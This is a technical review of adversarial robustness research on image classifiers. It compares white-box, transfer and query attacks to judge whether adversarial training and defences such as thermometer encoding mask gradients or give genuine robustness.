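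Tramèr and colleagues ran 20 black-box transfer attacks on each model at $\varepsilon = 16/256$. The strongest made the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassify 40.8% of photographs. The gap between black-box and white-box error depends on which white-box attack we compare this figure with. The last row uses Kurakin and colleagues' result for a network trained in the same way, at a nearly identical $\varepsilon$ of 16/255.

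| White-box attack on the trained Inception v3 | White-box error | Black-box gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 26.6% | +14.2 |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% | −17.5 |
| R+Step-LL | 64.8% | −24.0 |
| 20 gradient steps | 98.5% | −57.7 |

Part of the +14.2 reflects a difference in attack type, since the strongest transferred examples came from FGSM, not Step-LL. With Step-LL on both sides, the best transfer attack caused 36.3% errors, and the gap of +9.7 is still a clear sign that the network's own gradient was a worse guide than another model's. The third row shows the same problem without a second model. A random step followed by one gradient step (R+Step-LL) caused more errors than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. But on the trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps caused more errors (41.6%) than R+Step-LL (37.5%).

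The large negative gaps show that the masking was confined to the neighborhood of each image and that attackers could easily escape it, so they are not evidence against masking. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that this network had almost no robustness to a 20-step attack, and comparing only that attack with transfer would have given a gap of −57.7 points.

How much of the robustness was genuine depends on the attack. White-box Step-LL raised the undefended Inception v3's error rate 47.6 points above its rate on unaltered photographs, but raised the trained version's by only 4.6 points, an apparent reduction of 90%. The strongest transferred attack added 29.2 points for the undefended model and 18.8 for the trained one, so training removed about a third of the errors it caused. Against a 20-step white-box attack, training improved accuracy by less than one point. The survey *Adversarial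 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes the robustness from single-step training mainly to gradient masking. This is right for the white-box robustness, but masking cannot explain the smaller gain against transferred attacks, because they do not use the target's gradients.

### Ensemble adversarial training

One remedy is to train on multi-step attacks, which are harder for a network to learn to weaken. Kurakin and colleagues had tried this on ImageNet without benefit, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later reported the first PGD training at that scale. Training on R+FGSM took less computation, but it had the original problem again in Tramèr and colleagues' test. A digit classifier trained this way correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD. Later work on fast training studies a sudden form of this failure, called catastrophic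 overfitting.

Tramèr and colleagues instead proposed ensemble adversarial training, which uses other models to generate some of the adversarial examples. Those models are already trained and stay fixed, so the network cannot lower its loss on their examples by distorting its own gradient. The adversarial examples in each batch come from either the network in training or one of the fixed models, chosen at random.

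They trained three networks this way: an Inception v3 with two fixed models, another Inception v3 with three, and an Inception ResNet v2 with two. All the training examples came from Step-LL. They built the transferred test examples on three other models not used in training.

| Model | Error without attack | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transfer attack | Black-box gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
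| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | −18.4 |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | +14.2 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | +4.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | −9.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% | −6.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | +13.1 |
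| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | +1.0 |

Ensemble training lowered the error rate on transferred attacks but raised it on white-box Step-LL attacks. The increase was largest for the network trained with three fixed models, which was trained on the fewest adversarial examples generated from itself. Its error rate on transferred attacks was only 0.6 points lower than that of the network trained with two fixed models, so Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to generating training examples on models other than the one being trained, and little to the variety of examples.

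Ensemble training also improved the gradients. Single-step training had cut Step-LL's approximation ratio on Inception v3 from 19% to 7%. After ensemble training, the ratio was 13% with two fixed models and 18% with three. Two gradient steps again did better than R+Step-LL.

Ensemble training did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the networks' error rates under R+Step-LL and multi-step attacks were similar to those of the network with ordinary single-step training. Ensemble training largely corrected the gradients, but attacks that follow them still cause errors, so a network can have a small gap and a better approximation ratio with almost no white-box robustness.

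Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect protection against unseen transfer attacks. With high probability, a network's error on a new attack is at most its error on the training attacks, plus a measure of how much the new attack differs from them, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The bound is useful if the new attack is not much stronger on average than the training attacks, but nobody can calculate the difference for an attack that does not exist yet.

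### The NIPS 2017 competition

New attacks soon came from a competition that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted attack programs and defended classifiers, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense, with perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The attackers could not query the defenses during the evaluation. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

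Seventy defenses entered the first development round. The Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble training won with a score of 95.3%, more than five points ahead of the runner-up. The photographs were deliberately easy, and the network labeled 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues then published the model, so other teams could use its gradients to build their attacks. In the final round, where it served as a baseline, it came 56th with a score of 77.3%, and its accuracy against the most successful attack was 1.86%.

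The final score combines transfer attacks with white-box attacks on the published model, so it does not measure how much black-box robustness alone had declined. The worst-case figure is to be expected given the network's known weakness to white-box attacks.

Most of the leading final defenses built on the published model. One that randomly altered images before passing them to that model had the best worst-case accuracy of any entry, 53.6%. The overall winner, which used a separate network to remove adversarial noise, scored 95.3% on average but only 11.8% against its most successful attacker. An average that includes weak attacks is a poor guide to how a defense will fare against a capable opponent.

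### Later transfer and query attacks

The team that won both attack tracks used momentum, which carries part of each gradient over into the next step. Multi-step attacks had transferred poorly, probably because they fit the source model too closely, and momentum keeps them from doing so. Later attacks used other methods to prevent the same problem.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, exploited a feature of residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$. When the attacker computes the gradient, each block contributes a factor

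$$1 + \gamma \, \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} ,$$

where $\gamma = 1$ gives the true gradient. Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ below 1, which gives more weight to the path that skips the block's layers. The altered gradient is wrong for the source model but transfers better. They combined it with an existing method that averages gradients over shifted copies of the image, and built their examples on three undefended models at once.

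They attacked all three of Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained networks at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) later reported higher success rates, using Inception v3 and Inception v4 as sources.

| Ensemble-trained target | PGD transfer, Wu and colleagues | Combined attack, Wu and colleagues | 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
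| Inception v3, two fixed models | 37.6% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models | 32.7% | 85.1% | 90.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 23.5% | 77.8% | 82.5% |

Transferred PGD attacks gave results close to those of Tramèr and colleagues, so their tests were sound for the attacks of 2017. But better attacks using the same three source models caused two to three times as many errors. The theoretical bound does not rule this out, because these new attacks are much stronger than the ones used in training.

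On the Inception v3 trained with two fixed models, the combined attack's 87.7% would be almost 58 points above the white-box Step-LL result, although the two tests used different photographs. The single-step version had a gap of 14.2 points, even though its gradients were more distorted. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from comparing a strong transfer attack with a weak white-box one.

Ensemble training may still provide some protection. Wu and colleagues' best attack on an undefended Inception ResNet v2 succeeded 88.3% of the time, about ten points more than on the ensemble-trained version. But averaging over shifted copies alone fooled the defended network more often (66.2%) than the undefended one (56.8%). Wu and colleagues ran 20 steps against defended targets and 10 against undefended ones, so neither comparison is exact.

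Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged these results in an April 2020 revision. The 2018 abstract had claimed "strong robustness to black-box attacks." The revision changed "strong" to "stronger" and added that later attacks had reduced the best model's accuracy to 22%. It still maintained that ensemble training helps against such attacks, but described multi-step training as the better defense in both white-box and black-box settings. Researchers continue to use the three networks as test targets, and *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) lists them as "robust ensembles," but success against them is weak evidence that an attack can defeat a robust model.

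Attackers who can query the target do not need transfer. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used only the probabilities returned by the target to attack the Inception v3 trained with three fixed models. Its genetic algorithm keeps a small population of altered copies of a photograph and scores each by how strongly the target favors the attacker's chosen label. It then mixes the better copies, adds random changes and repeats. The algorithm computes no gradients, so gradient masking cannot misdirect its search.

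At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attack produced the chosen label for 95 of 100 photographs, compared with all 100 on an undefended Inception v3. The median successful attack took 21,966 queries, about twice the 11,081 needed without the defense. ZOO, an earlier query attack that estimates the gradient from small changes to individual pixel values, succeeded on only 6% of the photographs with the defense and 18% without it. A white-box attack using the network's actual gradients succeeded on all 100, so the number of queries needed to estimate gradients is a likelier reason for ZOO's failures than misleading gradients. Misleading gradients might still explain part of the drop from 18% to 6%.

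## Image models trained on multi-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues tested multi-step training, on which OpenAI's blog post had no evidence. They trained networks on PGD examples, then attacked them with white-box PGD and with examples transferred from other models. If the training had only masked the gradients, the transferred examples should have caused more errors than white-box PGD. They caused far fewer on CIFAR-10 and somewhat fewer on MNIST.

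### Training and attack settings

Goodfellow, Kurakin and their colleagues had trained on a mix of unaltered and adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with an adversarial version, made by running PGD from a random point within the budget. One run was enough each time an image came up, because the next run would start from a new point.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
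| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Training attack | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | PGD, 7 steps of 2/255 |
| Strongest white-box attack | PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | PGD, 20 steps, one random start |
| Network | Two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer | Residual network, ten times wider than the standard version |
| Accuracy after ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy after PGD training | 98.8% | 87.3% |

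Both accuracy figures are for unaltered images. PGD training cost 0.4 points on MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

### Clean, black-box and white-box errors

The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 64.2% under the strongest transfer attack and 45.8% under 20-step white-box PGD. The transfer attack ran seven-step PGD on a separate network with the same architecture and training but different random initial parameters. White-box PGD reduced accuracy by 41.5 percentage points, compared with 23.1 for the transfer attack.

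The black-box gap is therefore −18.4 points. Some of this gap arises because the two attacks used different numbers of steps. White-box PGD with seven steps left 50.0% accuracy, so the gap is −14.2 points when both attacks use seven steps.

The transfer attack added a little over half as many errors as white-box PGD did, so the network was partly vulnerable to black-box attack but more vulnerable to an attacker with its parameters. The paper doesn't report how much the two sets of errors overlap, so the network might classify fewer than 458 images correctly under both attacks.

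On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack, 95.4% under the strongest transfer attack and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack. The transfer attack used FGSM on a different architecture, which came from Tramèr and colleagues.

Wang and Yu (2019) repeated the comparison in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* while testing their own defense. They used different architectures and ten-step PGD, with nearly the same budgets.

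| PGD-trained network | Wrong without attack | Added by transfer | Added by white-box PGD | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 12.7% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and Yu | 24.7% | 19.6% | 14.6% | 41.2% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1.2% | 3.4% | 6.1% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, Wang and Yu | 1.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 92.9% |

The CIFAR-10 results agree well, given how different the networks were. The MNIST gap is smaller in both experiments, and its size depends on which white-box attack is used.

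Two public contests provide a further check. The organizers trained one network per dataset with PGD and released their code, but kept the networks' parameters secret while they collected transfer attacks. They then released the parameters and invited white-box attacks. For CIFAR-10, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists 63.39% accuracy under the best transfer attack and 47.04% under white-box PGD. The best transfer attack was still the organizers' own first entry when that part of the contest closed.

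Transfer attacks had more success on MNIST. The best one that *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists used a neural network trained to generate perturbations, and it left the target network with 92.76% accuracy. A single run of 100-step white-box PGD left 92.52%, so the gap (white-box accuracy minus transfer accuracy) was only −0.2 points. With 50 random starts, PGD left 89.62%, a gap of −3.1. White-box FGSM left 96.36%, a gap of +3.6, even though the target network had been trained on PGD. A network can therefore show a positive gap when the white-box attack is FGSM and still withstand much stronger attacks.

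### Which source models transfer

Mądry and colleagues trained narrow and wide CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. They then tested transfer between all combinations of size and training method, always using a source and a target with different initial parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the three wide targets on seven-step PGD examples from each source.

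| Source of the examples | Undefended target | FGSM-trained target | PGD-trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Undefended, narrow | 10.9% | 67.6% | 86.4% |
| Undefended, wide | 0.0% | 56.5% | 86.0% |
| FGSM-trained, narrow | 79.6% | 51.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM-trained, wide | 51.3% | 0.0% | 86.3% |
| PGD-trained, narrow | 79.1% | 67.4% | 72.1% |
| PGD-trained, wide | 79.7% | 71.6% | 64.2% |
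| The target itself (white-box) | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Examples from the two undefended sources lowered the PGD-trained target's accuracy by about one point, and those from the FGSM-trained sources lowered it no further. Examples from the narrow PGD-trained source lowered it by 15.2 points, and those from a retrained copy of the target by 23.1. PGD-trained sources do not produce stronger examples in general, since they lowered the undefended target's accuracy by only about 16 points, while an undefended source of the same size made it misclassify every image. All three targets were most vulnerable to examples from a retrained copy of themselves.

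A tester who used only undefended source models would have reported 86.0% black-box accuracy for the PGD-trained network, almost 22 percentage points too high. Of the source models that Carlini and colleagues suggest, only the strongly adversarially trained one would have revealed the vulnerability.

Resistance to adversarial examples made on undefended networks is also poor evidence of white-box robustness. The FGSM-trained target correctly classified 56.5% of the examples made on the wide undefended network, but white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. PGD examples made on a retrained copy of the target also reduced its accuracy to zero, without access to its parameters. The same attack from the PGD-trained target's own retrained copy left that target with 64.2% accuracy, so a retrained copy is a much more informative source than an undefended network.

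Oddly, white-box PGD left the undefended network in the first column with 4.1% accuracy, while transferred PGD left it with none. Increasing the white-box attack to 20 steps only reduced the gap from +4.1 points to +3.5. Ordinary networks can be so confident about some images that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. This may be the cause, though the paper doesn't discuss it. Whatever the cause, a gap of a few points does not show that adversarial training has masked gradients, because the undefended network has one too.

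Wang and Yu found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Their PGD-trained network was 75.3% accurate on unaltered images, 74.2% on PGD examples from an undefended source and 55.7% on PGD examples from a retrained copy. On MNIST the source mattered much less. In the MNIST contest, PGD examples from an undefended network were slightly more effective than those from an adversarially trained one, reducing accuracy to 96.81% compared with 97.79%.

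The CIFAR-10 pattern may arise because adversarially trained networks rely on similar features. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares which changes to an image leave each network's internal representation the same. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had more of these invariances in common with each other, even across architectures, than with normally trained networks. An attack on an undefended network can therefore exploit patterns that a PGD-trained network ignores, whereas an attack on a retrained copy has to use features that the target also uses.

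The similarity has limits. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) reports that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) retested this on three image datasets. Networks trained with larger budgets relied on more similar features, but their predictions on ordinary images agreed less. The disagreement arose mainly in the last layer, which turns features into labels.

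A retrained copy may therefore share many of the target's features but have different decision boundaries. This would explain why it is the best source and still falls well short of a white-box attack. The explanation is an inference from comparisons of features, and Klabunde and colleagues used networks trained to resist a different kind of perturbation, limited in overall length rather than in the change to each pixel.

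### An FGSM-trained network as a control

The FGSM-trained networks show gradient masking under the same tests. The narrow one correctly classified 87.4% of unaltered images and 90.9% of FGSM examples generated from its own gradients. Higher accuracy under attack than on unaltered images is a sign of label leaking. The network also correctly classified 90.7% and 90.2% of FGSM examples from the two other FGSM-trained networks, so the pattern that reveals the label seems to be common to networks trained this way.

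Other attacks lowered the target model's accuracy much further. FGSM examples from a PGD-trained source reduced it to 60.9%, PGD examples from the wide FGSM-trained network reduced it to 26.8%, and white-box PGD reduced it to 0%.

The next table compares this FGSM-trained network with the narrow PGD-trained one, which differs only in the training attack. The strongest transfer attack produced an error rate of 73.2% on the FGSM-trained network and 42.3% on the PGD-trained one.

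| White-box attack | Error, FGSM-trained | Black-box gap (points) | Error, PGD-trained | Black-box gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.1% | +64.1 | 48.3% | −6.0 |
| FGSM after random step | 9.6% | +63.6 | 44.1% | −1.8 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 100% | −26.8 | 52.9% | −10.6 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | −26.8 | 56.3% | −14.0 |

When the white-box attack is FGSM, the gap correctly indicates gradient masking in the FGSM-trained network. With PGD, the gap turns negative, but the white-box result alone shows that the network has no robustness. The PGD-trained network's gap is negative against all four attacks, and its error rate rises gradually as the attacks get stronger.

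The second row also shows the effect of adding a random step before FGSM. The step strengthened the attack on the undefended networks, lowering accuracy by almost eight points, but weakened it by 4.2 points on both the narrow and the wide PGD-trained networks. A nearly linear loss would produce this weakening, so PGD training probably made the loss around the images closer to linear. Single-step training had the opposite effect on Inception v3, where Tramèr and colleagues found sharp bends in the loss near the image.

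The random step barely affected the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, although it had revealed gradient masking in several digit networks and in Inception v3. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that this network had 90.4% robust accuracy.

### The effect of network size

The CIFAR-10 results only weakly support the claim by Mądry and colleagues that larger networks are less vulnerable to transferred attacks. PGD attacks transferred between two narrow PGD-trained networks lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, to 57.7%. Attacks transferred between two wide ones lowered it by 23.1 points, to 64.2%. The wide network was more accurate under attack, but it was also more accurate to begin with, and both networks lost about a quarter of their original accuracy.

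With the other kinds of training, pairs of wide networks were more vulnerable than pairs of narrow ones. Attacks transferred between two undefended networks left 6.6% accuracy when both were narrow and 0.0% when both were wide. For FGSM-trained pairs, accuracy was 40.3% when both were narrow and 0.0% when both were wide.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured the angle between two networks' gradients on the same image. The gradients of undefended networks were somewhat correlated, and using a larger network made transferred examples slightly less effective. FGSM training made the gradients much less correlated and reduced transfer considerably. These results are weak evidence about robustness, however, because the gradients would also be less correlated if FGSM training had distorted them.

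Network size mattered more for the training itself. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny digit-recognition network and kept doubling its size. At small sizes, ordinary training worked, but PGD training produced networks that gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell. Their explanation is that a robust network needs a more complicated boundary because it must separate whole boxes of allowed images, not just single points.

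If distorting the gradient were an easy way to defeat PGD, the small networks might have done that instead of failing to learn the task. Their failure is only weak evidence against masking, because a small network may also lack the flexibility to distort its gradients.

### Random restarts

A negative gap shows only that PGD is a stronger attack than the transfer attacks, and both could miss the same errors. Mądry and colleagues' main evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case is a test in which they ran it from 100,000 random starting points per image. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Yet the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They were also much lower on PGD-trained networks than on undefended ones.

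So the loss has many separate peaks of similar height, and it hardly matters which one PGD climbs. This is good evidence that the small obstacles that had defeated FGSM are not hiding errors in PGD-trained networks. If they were, PGD would get very different results from different starting points.

The experiment cannot exclude rare peaks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) explains that PGD finds an adversarial example only if it starts in the example's basin of attraction, the set of points from which the gradient steps lead there. If the basin takes up a share $p$ of the allowed region, the probability that $N$ random starts all miss it is

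$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If a basin covers a millionth of the region, 100,000 random starts would all miss it about 90% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a basin can easily be that small. An attacker who knew where the basin was could still use it.

PGD can miss a successful perturbation that exists within the allowed region. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a handwritten eight that a network classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, at a budget of 0.1. An exact solver, which searches the whole allowed region, found a perturbation that changed the prediction to a two. That network was trained on mathematical bounds rather than PGD examples, so the case doesn't show how often PGD fails on PGD-trained networks. Exact solvers are too slow to determine this for a network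 as large as the wide CIFAR-10 one.

PGD runs that reach similar losses can also end in different predictions, since a slightly higher loss can push an image over the decision boundary. In the contest, using ten random starts instead of one lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.04% to 45.21%, so a single run had found about 97% of the errors. On MNIST, 50 starts lowered it from 92.52% to 89.62%, and a single run had found only 72%. The claim that one run of PGD is nearly as good as many therefore holds much better for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

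### Attacks that do not follow gradients

Query attacks can look for errors that gradients do not lead to. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) attacked a wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had released. Their method changes every pixel value by the full budget, either up or down, without estimating a gradient. It starts with large blocks of pixels, flips a block's direction if the target's outputs show that this raises the loss, and then splits the blocks into smaller ones.

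On 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, this attack succeeded 48.0% of the time, using 1,261 queries on average. White-box PGD with 20 steps succeeded 47.2% of the time. The 0.8-point difference is eight images, and a few extra random starts would probably have added more than that to PGD's total. If gradient masking had kept PGD from finding many errors, a search without gradients should have found far more than PGD did.

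The network's "partial" black-box vulnerability was to transfer attacks, which were less effective than white-box attacks because the source models were imperfect copies of the network. An attacker who can query the network and see its probabilities does not need a copy, and in this test did as well as one who had the parameters.

A similar attack had exposed masking in other defenses. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, estimated the direction of attack by comparing the model's outputs at pairs of points a finite distance apart. Small bends in the loss affect such estimates less than they affect the exact gradient. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images before classifying them, from 75% to under 10%. The accuracy of PGD training fell only slightly, from 47%. Athalye and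 colleagues also found no obfuscated gradients in PGD training.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. Testing with a better attack can show that this difference is large, but not that it is zero. The case for PGD training therefore depends on how little new attacks have raised the loss over the years.

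*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) provides such a test by combining four attacks: two improved forms of PGD; an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, a random search that uses only queries. Together they lowered the CIFAR-10 contest network's accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. Of the 49 models in the main comparison, 13 lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. On the contest network, Square Attack alone left accuracy at 53.10%, 8.8 points higher than the 44.28% left by the best single white-box attack.

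The result for the MNIST contest network was less reassuring. Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy, but none of the three white-box attacks got below 90.57%, a gap of +2.0 points. One possible cause is that PGD training gave the network filters that ignore small changes to dark pixels, which can make the gradient zero there. A more elaborate gradient attack in the contest had already reached 88.32%, so gradients could be used to find errors that standard PGD missed.

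## Adversarial training with and without thermometer encoding

Mądry and colleagues were testing their own defense, whereas Athalye and colleagues' 2018 audit attacked nine defenses that other researchers had proposed. Two of the audit's results are closely comparable. One is for plain adversarial training on PGD examples, and the other is for similar training plus thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros before the network processes it. Both networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs, with an attack budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The encoded network's claimed robust accuracy was almost 30 percentage points higher than the plain network's, but after the audit it was 17 points lower.

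All nine defenses came from papers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The auditors broke six of these completely and one partially, using 100 to 10,000 gradient steps as needed.

### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviors that suggest a gradient attack is missing errors that exist:

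1. Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should do at least as well, so it has probably become stuck where small steps no longer raise the loss.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. This is a positive black-box gap, which the best possible white-box attack would never leave.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so the attack should always succeed.
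4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Even 100,000 random points within the budget make a crude search, and a useful gradient should do better.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so success should never fall, and a much larger budget should raise it considerably.

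They caution that these behaviors "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients." For example, the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues' experiments had misleading gradients at the original images, but PGD still fooled it every time, so a tester who used PGD would have seen neither of the first two signs.

The signs can also appear in models with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the fifth sign in a classifier trained on voting data, where an improved form of PGD did not become steadily more successful as the budget grew. Two other classifiers had gradients of exactly zero because of rounding in very confident models, as with defensive distillation. A modified loss function overcame this problem. The signs therefore show that an attack is failing, but the tester still has to find out why.

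Later researchers have tried to automate this diagnosis. Pintor (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six indicators that software can compute during an attack. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, found no single procedure that covers deterministic and randomized models as well as multimodal and agentic systems. Many evaluators still rely mainly on the second sign. *Fluently Lying* (2026), for example, calls it the primary signature of obfuscated gradients and, alongside other checks, counts the opposite result on an object detector as evidence against them.

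### How thermometer encoding works

Thermometer encoding starts from Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. It replaces each pixel value $x$ with $l$ entries, and entry $k$ records whether $x$ is above the threshold $k/l$:

$$\tau_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l .$$

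With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 is above the first six thresholds and becomes 1111110000. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move the value anywhere from 0.629 to 0.691 without changing the code. If the value starts at 0.69, the attacker can push it past 0.7, which changes the code to 1111111000.

The encoding therefore blocks some small changes completely but leaves many others available. If pixel values were spread evenly, the attacker could push about 60% of them across one of ten thresholds. With 16 levels, the attacker could do this to almost all of them. When a value crosses a threshold, the code changes by a whole entry, however small the change in brightness.

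The encoding also removes the gradient. The loss depends on $x$ only through the code, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}\,\frac{d\tau_k}{dx} .$$

Each $\tau_k$ is flat on both sides of its threshold, so $d\tau_k/dx$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Ordinary FGSM and PGD therefore have no gradient to follow.

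The developers knew this and built another attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the codes instead of the pixel values. They used it to train and test the encoded network. Buckman (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

The original black-box results already contradicted this figure. Examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. The black-box gap was therefore about +13 points, and robust accuracy was at most 67%.

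### Approximating the missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The forward pass runs a network on an input, and the backward pass works back through its layers to compute the gradient. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the layer with no useful slope with a similar, smoother function.

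In the earlier one-pixel example, the replaced layer was the rounding step. The same shortcut works for any function $g$ that changes the image only slightly before a classifier $f$ processes it. Since $g(x) \approx x$, the slope of $g$ should be close to 1, so the attacker can use the classifier's own gradient at $g(\hat{x})$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

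A thermometer code looks nothing like the pixel value it represents, so the attacker needs a different replacement. Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for each entry:

$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big) .$$

Rounding $\hat{\tau}_k$ up to a whole number gives $\tau_k$. (The paper prints a function that rounds down, which would make every entry zero for pixel values below 1.) The ramp has a slope of 1 wherever $x$ is above the threshold and 0 where it is below. For $x = 0.66$ and ten levels, three of the entries are:

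| Entry $k$ | Threshold | True entry $\tau_k$ | Slope of true entry | Ramp $\hat{\tau}_k$ | Slope of ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Substituting the ramp's slopes into the chain rule leaves the sum over the first six entries:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k} .$$

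This estimate is rough because it includes entries the attacker cannot change within the budget and leaves out the seventh, the next to switch on if the pixel gets brighter. But PGD needs only a direction that is right more often than not, and its many steps average out some of the errors. The forward pass has to keep the real encoding. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks on thermometer encoding were many times less effective when they used the ramp in both passes.

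With BPDA, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 80% under LS-PGA to 30% (20% in another version of the paper). The black-box gap went from +13 to −37 points, although the network and the transferred examples were the same. The original gap had the right sign but badly understated the problem, because the white-box test had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 points. Thermometer encoding without adversarial training had no robustness left.

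### The verdict on plain adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues' attacks left the plain adversarially trained network with 47% accuracy, in line with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, so the original claims stood. A slide from Athalye and colleagues' conference talk on the audit lists this network as a challenge for other researchers, with the note "We were not able to break it at all."

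They wrote that they believed the method does not cause obfuscated gradients, and gave two reasons. The gradients were useful, since their gradient-based attacks succeeded on some images, though not often enough to contradict the published results. Mądry and colleagues had also already tested for all five warning signs in their own evaluation.

The first ground is weak by itself, because an attack that follows the gradient can find some errors and miss others. It is stronger here because the same team had broken or partly broken seven other defenses in the same audit. The second ground matters because an adversarially trained network could still have learned to mask its gradients, and the term "obfuscated gradients" does not cover learned masking. The five tests are based on how attacks behave, so they can detect learned masking too.

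Athalye and colleagues added two reservations, neither about masking. One was that adversarial training is difficult at ImageNet scale, a practical obstacle that researchers began to overcome later the same year.

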